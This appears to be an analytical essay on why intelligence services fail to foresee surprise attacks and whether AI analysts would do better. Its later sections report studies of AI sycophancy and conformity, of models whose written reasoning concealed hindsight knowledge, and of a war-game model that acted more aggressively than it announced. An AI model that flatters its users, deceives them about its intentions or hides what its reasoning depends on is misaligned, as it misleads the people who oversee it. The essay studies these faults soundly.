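Betts blamed leaders more than analysts partly because leaders have so little time. Even during his brief time as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, he could not read all the analyses relevant to his job. Governments can train analysts, but they cannot easily change how a president thinks. The American Interest adds that, in Betts's view, top leaders are more likely to ignore intelligence than to misuse it.

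The months before September 11 are a plausible example. E-International Relations notes that President Bush's daily briefing on 6 August 2001 warned that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was determined to attack inside the United States. Bush's senior officials did not meet to consider a draft policy towards al-Qaeda until 4 September.

The six cases support Betts only in part. Stalin is the clearest example of a leader who rejected good intelligence. Pearce argues in *Strategic Blindness* that leaders also received credible warnings before Pearl Harbor and chose not to act, but none of those warnings identified Hawaii as the target. In 1973 and 2023, senior Israeli intelligence officers were wrong, and most politicians believed them. Intelligence officers also made most of the mistakes about Iraq's tubes and Curveball.

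According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Book Review* (2008), Betts thought it would have been irresponsible for the agencies to conclude that Iraq had no weapons. He considered the war mainly a policy failure, because the weapons would not have justified an invasion even if they had existed. That may be right, but it changes the question from who misjudged Iraq to who chose a bad policy. If every unwise use of an estimate counts as the leader's failure, leaders will always look worse than analysts.

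Betts's recommendations are modest. He wanted the head of American intelligence to be skilled in both analysis and politics, and able to explain to the president why the agencies disagreed, though this would work only if the president was willing to listen. He also suggested that every major estimate include the views of a generalist known for unusual thinking, who would argue that the opponent might break with past behaviour. Such a person might have helped in 1962, when American analysts thought Moscow would not be reckless enough to put missiles in Cuba.

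Betts thought governments should tolerate occasional disasters and adopt policies that depend less on accurate predictions. A state that doubts its knowledge of other countries should be less ambitious about controlling them.

In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Regan Copple (2024) applies a similar idea to military planning. She describes a meeting at which American officers argued for more than 90 minutes without agreeing on what would count as an unmistakable sign of war. She concludes that military plans should not depend on receiving one.

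### Jervis and the fall of the Shah

Robert Jervis reached a similar conclusion by studying why the CIA was slow to see that the Shah of Iran might fall. Robert Bowie, who ran the agency's analysis, asked him to investigate, and Jervis wrote his study in the spring of 1979. The study remained secret for about thirty years.

Many people blamed the CIA's failure to foresee the Shah's fall on its supposed dependence on SAVAK, his secret police, for information. Jervis rejects this explanation. The analysts sensibly expected the Shah to survive because his army and police were intact, and unarmed protesters rarely overthrow a ruler with loyal security forces. They expected him to use those forces if the protests became dangerous, so while he held back, they could conclude that he did not feel seriously threatened. Almost nothing short of his fall could refute this reasoning, and by then a warning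 would be useless.

The Shah was also seriously ill with cancer, which very few people knew. He probably held back partly because he did not expect to live long and doubted that his son could rule a country held down by force. Without knowing about his illness, even an expert on Iran could easily misinterpret his restraint. The CIA's senior Iran analyst knew the country's language, religion and politics very well, but made the same mistake as people who knew much less.

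Jervis argues more broadly that people have to interpret evidence using beliefs they already hold. A reader with no idea of how governments fall could learn little about the Shah's future from a report of crowds in Tehran. An analyst who believed that loyal security forces protect a ruler would have been right in most countries, and one who abandoned that belief whenever a crowd gathered would have predicted many revolutions that never happened. Relying on existing beliefs therefore leads to both successes and failures, and analysts cannot stop doing it without losing the successes too.

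Many failures involve exceptions to generally sound rules. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, CIA officers joked that the analysts had got it right and the Soviets had got it wrong.

But analysts can use prior beliefs and still test them. In 1978 an analyst could have asked what the Shah would do if he were losing his nerve. The Shah might do very little, which was what the CIA was seeing. That would have been a reason to raise the estimated chance of revolution without abandoning the general rule. Jervis wants analysts to do more of this testing. According to a summary by the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, he traces errors partly to analysts who did not realize what their judgements depended on, and to an organization that did not look for weaknesses in those judgements.

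Better analysis might not have saved American policy in Iran. Jervis notes that the American government was deeply divided and may not have had any good options.

Jervis also argues that because failures keep recurring, and there is no reason to think they have become rarer, they cannot be avoided altogether. This is weaker than his argument about exceptions, since smallpox also recurred for centuries before people eradicated it. He also says that nobody can estimate how often intelligence fails, which means nobody can be confident that the rate has stayed the same.

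### The case against inevitability

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, puts much more blame on the design of intelligence agencies. *The Future of Intelligence* (Immerman, Betts and colleagues, 2023) describes her decades of work on faults that the American agencies, especially the CIA, have had since their creation. In her account of September 11, the agencies had years after the Cold War to adapt to terrorism and failed to do so. Some of the opportunities they missed were ordinary administrative tasks that did not require knowing bin Laden's intentions. For example, the CIA knew about two of the future hijackers but did not put them on a watchlist in time. *Reflections on Readings on 9/11, Iraq WMD, and Detention and Interrogation Program* (Petersen, 2017) revisits this episode.

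This is a good reply to anyone who blames such failures on the difficulty of knowing people's intentions. It is a weaker objection to Betts, who expected agencies to resist reforms and let them decay. In 1998 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told the intelligence agencies that they were at war with al-Qaeda, but he had little control over most of their priorities and budgets. Congress and the president could have given him more control, so the failure to adapt was avoidable, but the analysts could not have avoided it alone. Zegart still thinks the agencies can adapt to new technology, and she proposes a separate agency for open-source intelligence.

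Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott focus on individuals instead, and argued in a 2008 article that governments should change the analyst and not the system. Their best example is Eli Zeira, because several of his subordinates were more worried about war in 1973 than he was. If capable people in the same service reached a better conclusion, the evidence cannot have been too ambiguous for anyone to interpret.

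Governments would still have to identify the better analysts before a crisis, but Zeira's confidence had won him admiration only five months earlier. Replacing one person also helps less when many people share the same mistaken belief. In 2023 Shin Bet and Military Intelligence both underestimated Hamas, as did the red teams that were supposed to challenge them.

Erik Dahl found that precise warnings work when leaders are receptive, which challenges Betts's view that ambiguity in the evidence is permanent. Better collection can sometimes remove much of that ambiguity, as American codebreaking did before Midway. A government can therefore prevent some surprises by investing in codebreakers and agents, even without wiser analysts. But a leader may still dismiss a precise warning, as Stalin did before Germany invaded in 1941.

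Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett examined three cases in which they think the warning was clear: the Korean War, North Vietnam's Tet Offensive of 1968 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. According to Copple, they found that presidents and defence officials largely failed to recognize these warnings because they were pursuing other policies, some of which conflicted with the intelligence. On this account, ambiguity was not the main obstacle, and different leaders could have responded in time. The Strategy Bridge's *Failure to Communicate* quotes a similar view of Korea, that the disaster near the Yalu river in 1950 was "completely predictable" and the fault of a policymaker who wanted intelligence to support his existing views.

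Hindsight may make these warnings look clearer than they were. The CIA's joke about Afghanistan makes sense only if the analysts had expected Moscow not to invade, or at least had thought an invasion would be foolish. If the three scholars are right about the other two cases, those cases support Betts's view that leaders are often to blame but weaken his claim that ambiguity makes such failures inevitable.

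### Three meanings of "inevitable"

Much of this disagreement comes from using "inevitable" for three different claims. The most modest is that some intelligence failure will eventually happen. Betts and Jervis argue well for this claim, and the critics do not refute it. *Intelligent Design*, a 2008 essay on intelligence reform, compares analysts' work to a join-the-dots puzzle in which many dots are missing or unnumbered. Analysts who attempt enough of these puzzles will eventually get one wrong.

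The inevitability of some intelligence failures would not mean that nothing can lower their rate. Suppose a state faces 200 independent crises, with a 2% chance of a serious intelligence failure in each. It should expect four failures, and the chance of at least one is about 98%. If a reform halves the risk in each crisis to 1%, the expected number of failures falls to two, but the chance of at least one is still about 87%.

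Betts argues that intelligence work can be improved, but only slightly, because the changes that would help most are the hardest to make. He writes that "marginal reforms may reduce the probability of error", and Dujmovic quotes him describing even the most stubborn obstacles as "not immune to defeat".

Some evidence supports more optimism. The Canadian forecasts show that senior analysts can be more accurate than junior ones, and Midway shows how much agencies can achieve with better collection. *Limits of Prediction*, an article published by the CIA, says that much of the future is unpredictable but that hiring, training and technology could still improve forecasting. Useful methods can also spread slowly. Jack Davis, a veteran CIA analyst quoted in *Why Bad Things Happen*, took about 20 years to appreciate the value of structured analysis, in which analysts set out their reasoning step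 by step. Agencies' slow adoption of good methods may therefore explain part of the persistent failure rate, although nobody has measured how much.

An official who responds to a disaster by saying that intelligence failures are inevitable has not shown that this one was. No general argument can show that, because the answer depends on what people knew and could have done at the time. The CIA could have compared Iraq's tubes with the Italian rocket, and Zeira could have switched on the listening devices earlier. Neither step would have guaranteed a correct estimate, but both were available. The surprise at Pearl Harbor would have been much harder to avoid.

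## Causes inside the analyst: would AI systems share them?

Many of the mistakes in the six cases came from the analysts themselves, who overlooked reports, clung to a theory, bent their conclusions to suit a superior or went along with their colleagues. An AI analyst today would probably be a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text and is then trained further to give useful answers. It learns from human writing, so it could pick up human faults. Researchers have tested for several of these faults, though mostly with exam questions and everyday tasks instead of intelligence files, and often on models that newer ones have since replaced.

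### Reading everything at once

Some of the failures happened because nobody read the right document in time. In December 1941 the Americans intercepted messages about anti-torpedo nets at Pearl Harbor but translated them only after the attack. In 2002 the Army's rocket specialists did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, which the Department of Energy had published a year earlier. A language model can translate a message in seconds and compare it with the rest of the file, so it could probably have prevented both mistakes if it had been given the documents.

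A few years ago, an Air Force team was already using a language model to summarize incoming mission reports, a job that takes several people weeks by hand (Caballero and Jenkins, 2024, *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications*). Thousands of analysts across all 18 American intelligence agencies were also using Osiris, a CIA tool that summarizes material and answers questions about it. Osiris worked only on open sources.

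An AI system that reads faster than a person still can't use documents it isn't allowed to see. Washington kept MAGIC from Hawaii to protect the source, and an AI analyst on Kimmel's staff would have known no more about the harbour grid than he did. Giving a system access to everything would also create security problems. Under American rules, some facts that are harmless separately become classified when combined, so the system would constantly produce new secrets. It would also let a spy steal from many files in one place.

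A government could let the system read everything but restrict what it tells each user. Even a system restricted this way would have been useful in 1941. Stark and Turner believed for more than six months that Kimmel was receiving MAGIC, and a system with access to the distribution lists could have told them he was not.

Governments may also be slow to use the AI they buy. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, includes former Navy secretary Richard Danzig's comparison of a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

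### Clinging to a first answer

Anchoring is the tendency of an early number or suggestion to pull later estimates toward it. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found that hints in a question shifted the models' answers. Telling a model to ignore the hint or to reason step by step was not enough to fix this, but giving it information from several angles worked better.

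Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models perform when information arrives gradually, as it does in a crisis. They gave 15 models tasks such as writing code and solving math problems, with the same instructions either given all at once or split across a conversation. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions were split. The models often guessed at a solution before they had enough information, then relied too heavily on the guess. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers put all the pieces into one message.

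Israeli analysts in 1973 similarly explained away the signs of war one at a time. To counter this, an AI service could give the whole file to a fresh copy of the model every morning, without the previous day's estimate. Zeira's staff could not do the same, because people cannot forget their own opinions at will.

Hiding the earlier estimate does seem to matter. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked three models, Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, to choose between two answers, then gave them advice from another model and let them choose again. The models were much more reluctant to change their minds when they could see their first answer. But they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed. The same model could therefore be stubborn about its own estimate and still give in too easily to an objection. Both tendencies depart from Bayes'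 rule, under which the weight of advice depends only on its reliability.

Users can also build a theory into a model without meaning to. The forecasting website Metaculus tells its own AI forecasters to lean towards the status quo because change is usually slow. This is good advice for most questions, but if a model has already allowed for how rare wars are, giving the status quo extra weight counts the base rate twice.

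### Telling users what they want to hear

An AI analyst has no career to protect, and nobody can threaten it with a firing squad, as Stalin could threaten his intelligence officers. But it has been rewarded for winning approval. After a model has learned from text, developers usually have people or other models rate its answers, then adjust it to produce more answers like the ones that score well.

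A small project shows how raters' tastes get into a model. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model that they trained only on text from before 1931. They then trained it to follow instructions, using a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the judge, and its average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this training, an earlier, smaller version wrote in numbered lists like those on a modern website, though nobody had asked for them.

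If raters like agreement, training can produce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they seem to want to hear. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mathematical and medical questions and then disputed their answers. The models gave way in 58% of cases. They moved to a correct answer in about 44% of all cases, as an open-minded analyst should when someone points out a mistake, and to a wrong one in about 15%. A general who keeps asking "Are you sure?" might therefore change a model's assessment as well as a human analyst's.

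In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signals that had kept flattery in check. A ministry that trained its own AI analyst on officials' ratings would risk teaching it to tell officials what they wanted to hear, which would politicize every copy of the analyst at once.

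Sycophancy is much easier to detect in a model than in a person. An inspector can give a model the same file twice, once with a note that the president favours war and once with a note that the president opposes it, and compare the estimates. Nobody could rerun the 2002 estimate on Iraq under a president who did not want to invade, so the official inquiries had to ask analysts whether they had felt pressure, and the analysts had reasons to say no.

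### Groups of agents

Groupthink is the tendency of a close group to settle on a shared view and stop questioning it. Israel's inquiry into October 7 criticized something similar, a culture that preferred harmony to debate. Researchers have looked for groupthink in AI by adapting an experiment from the 1950s, in which the psychologist Solomon Asch had actors give obviously wrong answers before the real participant spoke. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) had language models answer reasoning problems after seeing other agents' answers. The models tended to conform when the other agents were wrong, and the size of the majority and the length of the interaction affected how much they conformed. Prompting a model to reflect on its answer reduced conformity.

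An organization can avoid some of this by collecting each agent's answer before showing it the other agents' answers. This is easier to enforce in software than among human analysts, who talk to each other informally.

Even isolated copies of one model are not independent advisers, because they learned from the same text and received the same training. Suppose the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging 100 copies then reduces the error only about as much as averaging two independent analysts would, since 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) is about 2. Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Levine and colleagues point out that modern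 models are closely related because they all learned, directly or indirectly, from the web. A president told that a hundred AI analysts agree should therefore ask how many would have disagreed if the first one had been wrong.

### How well AI systems forecast

These faults have not stopped AI systems from becoming very good forecasters. Metaculus runs a regular contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, and hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots cannot copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals in each season. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

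| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer 2026 result is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. However, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

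In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. In the spring, teams of two to ten bots did slightly better than the top bot alone, but larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined. Combining forecasts works when the forecasters are good and make different mistakes.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), an AI has now won the seasonal Cup for the first time. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, admits to having changed his mind. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. (He now works with a company that makes an AI forecaster.)

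Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and an ordinary person 62.8. Answering 50% to every question would score 50, and being always certain and always right would score 100, so superforecasters and the best AI systems are both well short of perfect.

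The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the AI systems are answering newer questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the statistical adjustment for this difference becomes less reliable with time. It is also unclear how much of the skill is the systems' own. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they could see, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore rank highly by copying that price. This objection does not apply to the Metaculus contest between the two teams, because the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

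### What the questions leave out

Typical questions in the spring 2026 Metaculus contest were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. Surprise attacks are much rarer than events like these, and the best evidence about them is secret. The attacker, unlike Tesla, is also trying to deceive the forecaster.

Skill at predicting rare events also has little effect on average scores. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a test with 50 questions about events that are 50% likely and 50 about events that are 5% likely. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but gives a 50% probability for each of the others. Her Brier score, on which lower is better, is 0.125. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but is moderately good at predicting the others, and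 he scores about 0.10. He ranks first, although an intelligence service worried about surprise attacks should hire her.

A benchmark can also look more relevant to war than it is. In the version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined, more than half of the 6,402 questions concerned security and defence. But 3,220 of these came from a database of conflict statistics and followed a few templates, such as whether violence in some region would increase. A model can do well on them by relying on the pattern that violent places tend to stay violent. That pattern would not have helped predict Syria's attack on the Golan Heights in 1973.

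In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks the important task now is to learn how quickly AI forecasters get worse as the kinds of question become less familiar. About a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. Leaders in a crisis constantly ask such questions, for example "If we mobilize, will they attack?" Researchers are using *Freeciv* to study questions of cause and effect, because in this strategy game they can reload a saved position, change one decision and watch what follows.

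Alexander also gives an example of a shared blind spot. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. AI has since solved one. A single miss like this is weak evidence of a blind spot, but Alexander notes that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Human and AI forecasters apparently made the same mistake, so comparing their forecasts would not have revealed it.

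### Why Pearl Harbor is a bad test

Testing whether a modern model could predict the attack on Pearl Harbor from the files of November 1941 would be worthless, because its training data include thousands of accounts of the attack. Fischhoff's students had the same problem. They could not ignore a known outcome even when he asked them to.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, measured how well models can ignore what they have learned. They gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some about events the models had probably read about in training and others about events too recent for that. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Had the models done so, they should have performed about equally well on both groups. The instruction removed only 48% of their advantage on the older events. In politics and geopolitics it removed 33%, perhaps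 because the models had read so much about elections and wars.

One comparison makes it unlikely that the older questions were simply easier. On the same questions from late 2024, a DeepSeek model that had probably been trained on the answers scored 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended earlier, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on events that were in neither model's training data.

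Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the leak. Models trained to reason at length produced explanations that were 98.8% free of references to later events, yet they benefited more than the other models from knowledge they had been told not to use. An investigator who read such an explanation of Pearl Harbor might find careful reasoning about fuel, carriers and radio silence without learning that the model had started from the answer. Anyone who relies on an AI analyst's written reasoning to find out what its estimate depends on could be misled in the same way. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tries to make instructions to ignore later events work better, but an instruction cannot remove what a model has already learned.

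Outcomes can leak in less obvious ways. A tester may let a model search the web but block pages published after a certain date. Paleka and colleagues found that a search for "wuhan" limited to the years before the COVID-19 pandemic still prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only later. The choice of question can also reveal the answer. Someone who asks in 2026 for a prediction about Hawaii in the first week of December 1941 is hinting that something happened there.

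One way to keep knowledge of later events out of a model is to train it only on old text. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), the Ranke-4B models have cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes another model and checks it for leaks with questions about 2,344 historical events, including many from after its cutoff. Leaks are hard to prevent, because old books can have modern introductions and scanned documents can carry the wrong date. Levine and colleagues found that their pre-1931 model had picked up information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. It still rates a second world war as unlikely, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. These models are also far weaker than the best modern ones, so if one of them failed to predict Pearl Harbor, we would learn little about what a modern system could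 do with the same files.

The most reliable method is to ask about events that have not happened yet and wait, as Metaculus does. An intelligence agency could do this with its own secret material by having an AI analyst record a probability for each question its human analysts are working on. It could then seal the forecasts and score both sets later, as Mandel and Barnes scored the Canadian analysts. Surprise attacks would still be too rare to score.

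## Causes outside the analyst: what would remain for AI analysts and agents

An AI analyst without any human faults would still face opponents trying to fool it and leaders who might not listen, and it would have only the information that someone had collected. Joel Brenner, a former American counterintelligence official, argues that AI will not end strategic surprise, for reasons like these.

### Brenner's argument

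Brenner accepts that AI will improve planning and short-term political forecasts, but his first doubt is about the data. Countries such as North Korea are hard to spy on, some of what agencies collect is corrupt, and legal limits and classification rules restrict access to other material. Developers can add synthetic data, which algorithms generate to resemble real data, but this also resembles the past. Brenner thinks a system that has learned only from history is prone to the mistake American analysts made about Cuba in 1962, when they relied on Moscow's past behaviour.

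Even a good forecast can fail if the people receiving it have already made up their minds. Besides Eli Zeira in 1973, Brenner's examples include President Trump's certainty that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz. He also argues that the future is not yet determined. Weather forecasters face this problem too, but governments react to each other's moves, while the rain doesn't stop because people carry umbrellas. He thinks more humanlike AI would not help, because it would have its own biases, defend them persuasively, and could still be surprised.

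Missing data and an opponent who reacts would limit any analyst, however capable. An analyst cannot use information that nobody collected, and an enemy who sees the defender's preparations can change a plan the defender had predicted correctly.

Brenner's point about training on the past is weaker, because human analysts also have only the past to learn from. A system that had studied hundreds of crises could learn that leaders sometimes break with precedent, and could have given missiles in Cuba a serious probability. AI systems now roughly match professional forecasters on questions about new events, so learning from the past does not limit them to predicting that it will repeat. We don't know whether they would do as well on surprise attacks.

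He infers that artificial general intelligence will have humanlike biases because he defines it as AI capable of human thought and emotion. A system could match human abilities without being as stubborn as Zeira, although current models share some human faults. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is sometimes surprised, so we can't infer how often a machine will be surprised from the fact that it can be.

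Brenner adds that if rival AI systems within a government did agree, surprise would become more likely. That is a danger when the systems agree because they learned from the same text. But they might also agree because the evidence is strong. In February 2022, a consensus in Paris and Berlin that Russia would attack would have made surprise less likely.

### The case for large gains

Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) are more hopeful in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*. The study was a joint project of the Special Competitive Studies Project in the United States and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, and drew on interviews with officials, academics and companies. The three expect AI to help most by tracking many more signs of rising danger and by quickly working out what might follow a shock. The second use could be particularly valuable in countries that intelligence services barely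 watch. They compare the approach to monitoring the tinder and predicting the path of a forest fire without knowing when someone will strike the match.

They cite two encouraging examples. The company Rhombus Power reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and an American military system called Raven Sentry predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. But they do not report how many false alarms either system raised, so the examples are weak evidence of skill.

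Some of the study's technical judgements are out of date. It found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical crises. That may still be true of surprise attacks, but AI forecasting in general has improved greatly. The study recommended collecting standardized data on tens of thousands of conflicts to build a general model of how wars start, but today's best forecasting systems are general language models that did not need such a model first. It described generative AI as less susceptible to human biases, but later tests have found anchoring and a tendency to give in to users. Its proposal to check models by asking whether they could have predicted Pearl Harbor does not work for a model trained on accounts of the attack.

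Its two main obstacles have held up much better: data on conflicts are scarce and inconsistent, and individual leaders can act impulsively or change their minds.

### Information that nobody has

Agencies miss some information because they have too few people to handle it, as with the Japanese naval messages of 1941 and Hamas's communications at night and at weekends after 2021. AI systems can work all night and could probably close many such gaps. But they could not have interpreted Hamas's radio calls, because Israel had stopped intercepting them.

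Pruet and colleagues raise the more radical possibility that AI could work out a secret from information that nobody is protecting. They distinguish technological secrets, which concern the physical world, from social secrets, such as what ministers said about a war plan. A clever enough outsider can rediscover a technological secret. Britain's signals intelligence agency invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret, but outsiders later rediscovered and published it. For social secrets, they suggest that in an extreme case AI might approximate what people said in private without a spy or leak.

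They present this as an open question. It would be an enormous gain, but even a perfect account of private conversations can mislead. In 2002 many senior Iraqi officers believed that their country had chemical weapons, so an accurate reconstruction of their conversations might have strengthened the mistaken American estimate.

The same methods would help attackers. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could use AI to locate American forces from patterns in their operations. AI could also create secrets that are harder to detect, since a state might make a military breakthrough inside a small data centre that looks ordinary from outside.

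Running human sources may also become harder. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) draws on his experience as a CIA officer to describe how AI could search camera footage for meetings between case officers and their agents. Until now, following a well-trained officer has required several teams, so only the most capable services could do it regularly. Mulligan thinks human sources will become more important as other kinds of intelligence become cheap and easy to fake. If he is right, agents like Ashraf Marwan will become harder to protect just as governments need them more.

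### Decisions that nobody has made

No amount of collection can reveal a decision that a leader has not made. If Putin was still undecided in December 2021, a better analyst could only have estimated the odds more accurately and updated them faster.

According to Balakrishnan and colleagues, the CIA has tried using AI to help its analysts anticipate foreign leaders' decisions. A simulated leader could help test assumptions. French officials, for example, could have asked a simulated Putin how he would act if he expected a quick victory. But the simulation would be only as good as the evidence about the leader's beliefs, and a leader who knew that opponents were simulating him would have a reason to act out of character.

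Some crises begin with people whom no intelligence service is watching. Balakrishnan and colleagues mention the fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. An AI system might have recognized that Tunisia was unstable, but it would have had no realistic way to identify him or predict the day he would act.

### Deception in both directions

AI could expose some deceptions by comparing sources more thoroughly than people do. Before the Iraq war, a system that traced every claim to its origin could have flagged that the CIA's three reports about uranium from Niger rested on the same documents, and that analysts were still using a known fabricator's report on mobile weapons factories.

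Mulligan also sees a role for AI in checking human sources. He cites a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, and expects it to do worse in the field. Even at 98% accuracy, it would flag many honest people if most sources are honest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sources are fabricators and the system is right about 98% of each group. It would flag 49 fabricators and 19 honest people, so more than a quarter of those flagged would be innocent. It also could not have helped with Curveball while German intelligence refused to let the Americans question him.

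AI also makes lying much easier. Few people have the skill to invent a convincing source and maintain the story for years. Mulligan points out that an official who wants extra income could now run a language model at home, give it the names and structure of a ministry, and generate plausible reports indefinitely. Fabricators once needed an intelligence agency's help to produce convincing photographs and documents, but widely available models can now make them. The models can also write one false story in several styles, so it seems to come from independent sources.

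Physical signs that are hard to fake may therefore become more valuable. For example, an AI system can forge an order to move blood supplies much more easily than it can get the blood moved.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how models cope with false signals by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn, a model announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could be different. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At middle levels, its actions were more aggressive than announced 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this record but did not adapt to it. Axelrod's warning about double agents also applies here, since Claude's reliability at low levels of escalation was a poor guide to its behavior at higher ones.

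The game did not include forged documents or invented informants. A closer test would plant false reports in a realistic intelligence file and measure how far they moved a model's estimate. In an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, which suggests that one well-placed false report might move the estimate too far.

### Costly alerts and leaders who do not act

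Better analysis can reduce false alarms, but it does not make an alert less disruptive. Calling up reservists takes them away from their jobs whether a person or a machine recommended it. In the example of the two states across a river, even a perfect reasoner sometimes stood down before an attack because an alert was not worth the disruption. AI could help by finding less disruptive precautions, and Brenner expects it to be good at working out where to place limited forces.

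Balakrishnan and colleagues caution that earlier warning may also lead leaders to decide that the problem can wait.

An AI analyst cannot force a leader to act. It could show its record of past forecasts, which might have helped Richard Sorge's case with Stalin. But a good record on mostly routine questions would be little evidence that it can predict surprise attacks. It might also be more persuasive than a human analyst, which would help if its estimate was right but do harm if it was wrong.

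Leaders may trust a machine too much or too little, depending on when a crisis comes. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects people to overrate a new technology at first and stop looking for its errors, which is known as automation bias. Later, the technology may improve faster than its reputation, and people then ignore good advice.

### From analysts to agents

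Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says "war"*, distinguish two ways AI could influence a decision to go to war. A decision-support system advises the people who make the final choice. An automated defence system could start the fighting on its own judgement, for example by responding to a cyberattack. The first is an AI analyst and the second is an AI agent.

An AI agent does not have to persuade anyone before it acts. If one had controlled the Soviet air force in June 1941, it could have dispersed the planes as soon as it judged an attack likely enough, and no district commander could have cancelled an order to take off because he suspected a provocation.

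But giving an agent control also removes people who are right to doubt a warning. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system showed American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system. Petrov's superiors might also have doubted it, so we cannot know how close war was.

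A capable agent might have doubted the warning too, since a real attack was very unlikely to begin with. However, Horowitz notes that developers would have to train missile-warning systems on simulated attacks, because there have been almost no real ones. Nobody could be confident that such a system would recognize a new kind of false alarm, and opponents might learn to produce one deliberately.

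Suppose a warning system raises 210 alarms, of which ten are true. An official rejects four in five of the false alarms, but also one in five of the true ones. The state then responds to eight attacks and 40 false alarms. An agent that acted on every alarm would respond to all ten attacks and to 200 false alarms. The agent may well be the better choice if the response is to move aircraft into shelters. If the response is to launch missiles, both arrangements are unacceptable, but the agent is far worse.

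Two agents could also react to each other before any person understood what was happening. Erskine and Miller give the example of autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles whose encounters escalate unintentionally. Governments have some reason to be careful, and Horowitz reports that France, China, Britain and the United States have said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. He expects states to take fewer risks with AI when they are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack.

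### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Payne's simulation of 21 games and 329 turns shows how some recent models behaved when they had to forecast and act. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and then chose its own. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from verbal descriptions of actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these actions on a scale the models didn't see. Nuclear threats started at 125 points, the use of tactical nuclear weapons started at 450, and all-out nuclear war scored 1,000. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The models also described their opponents' habits fairly accurately.

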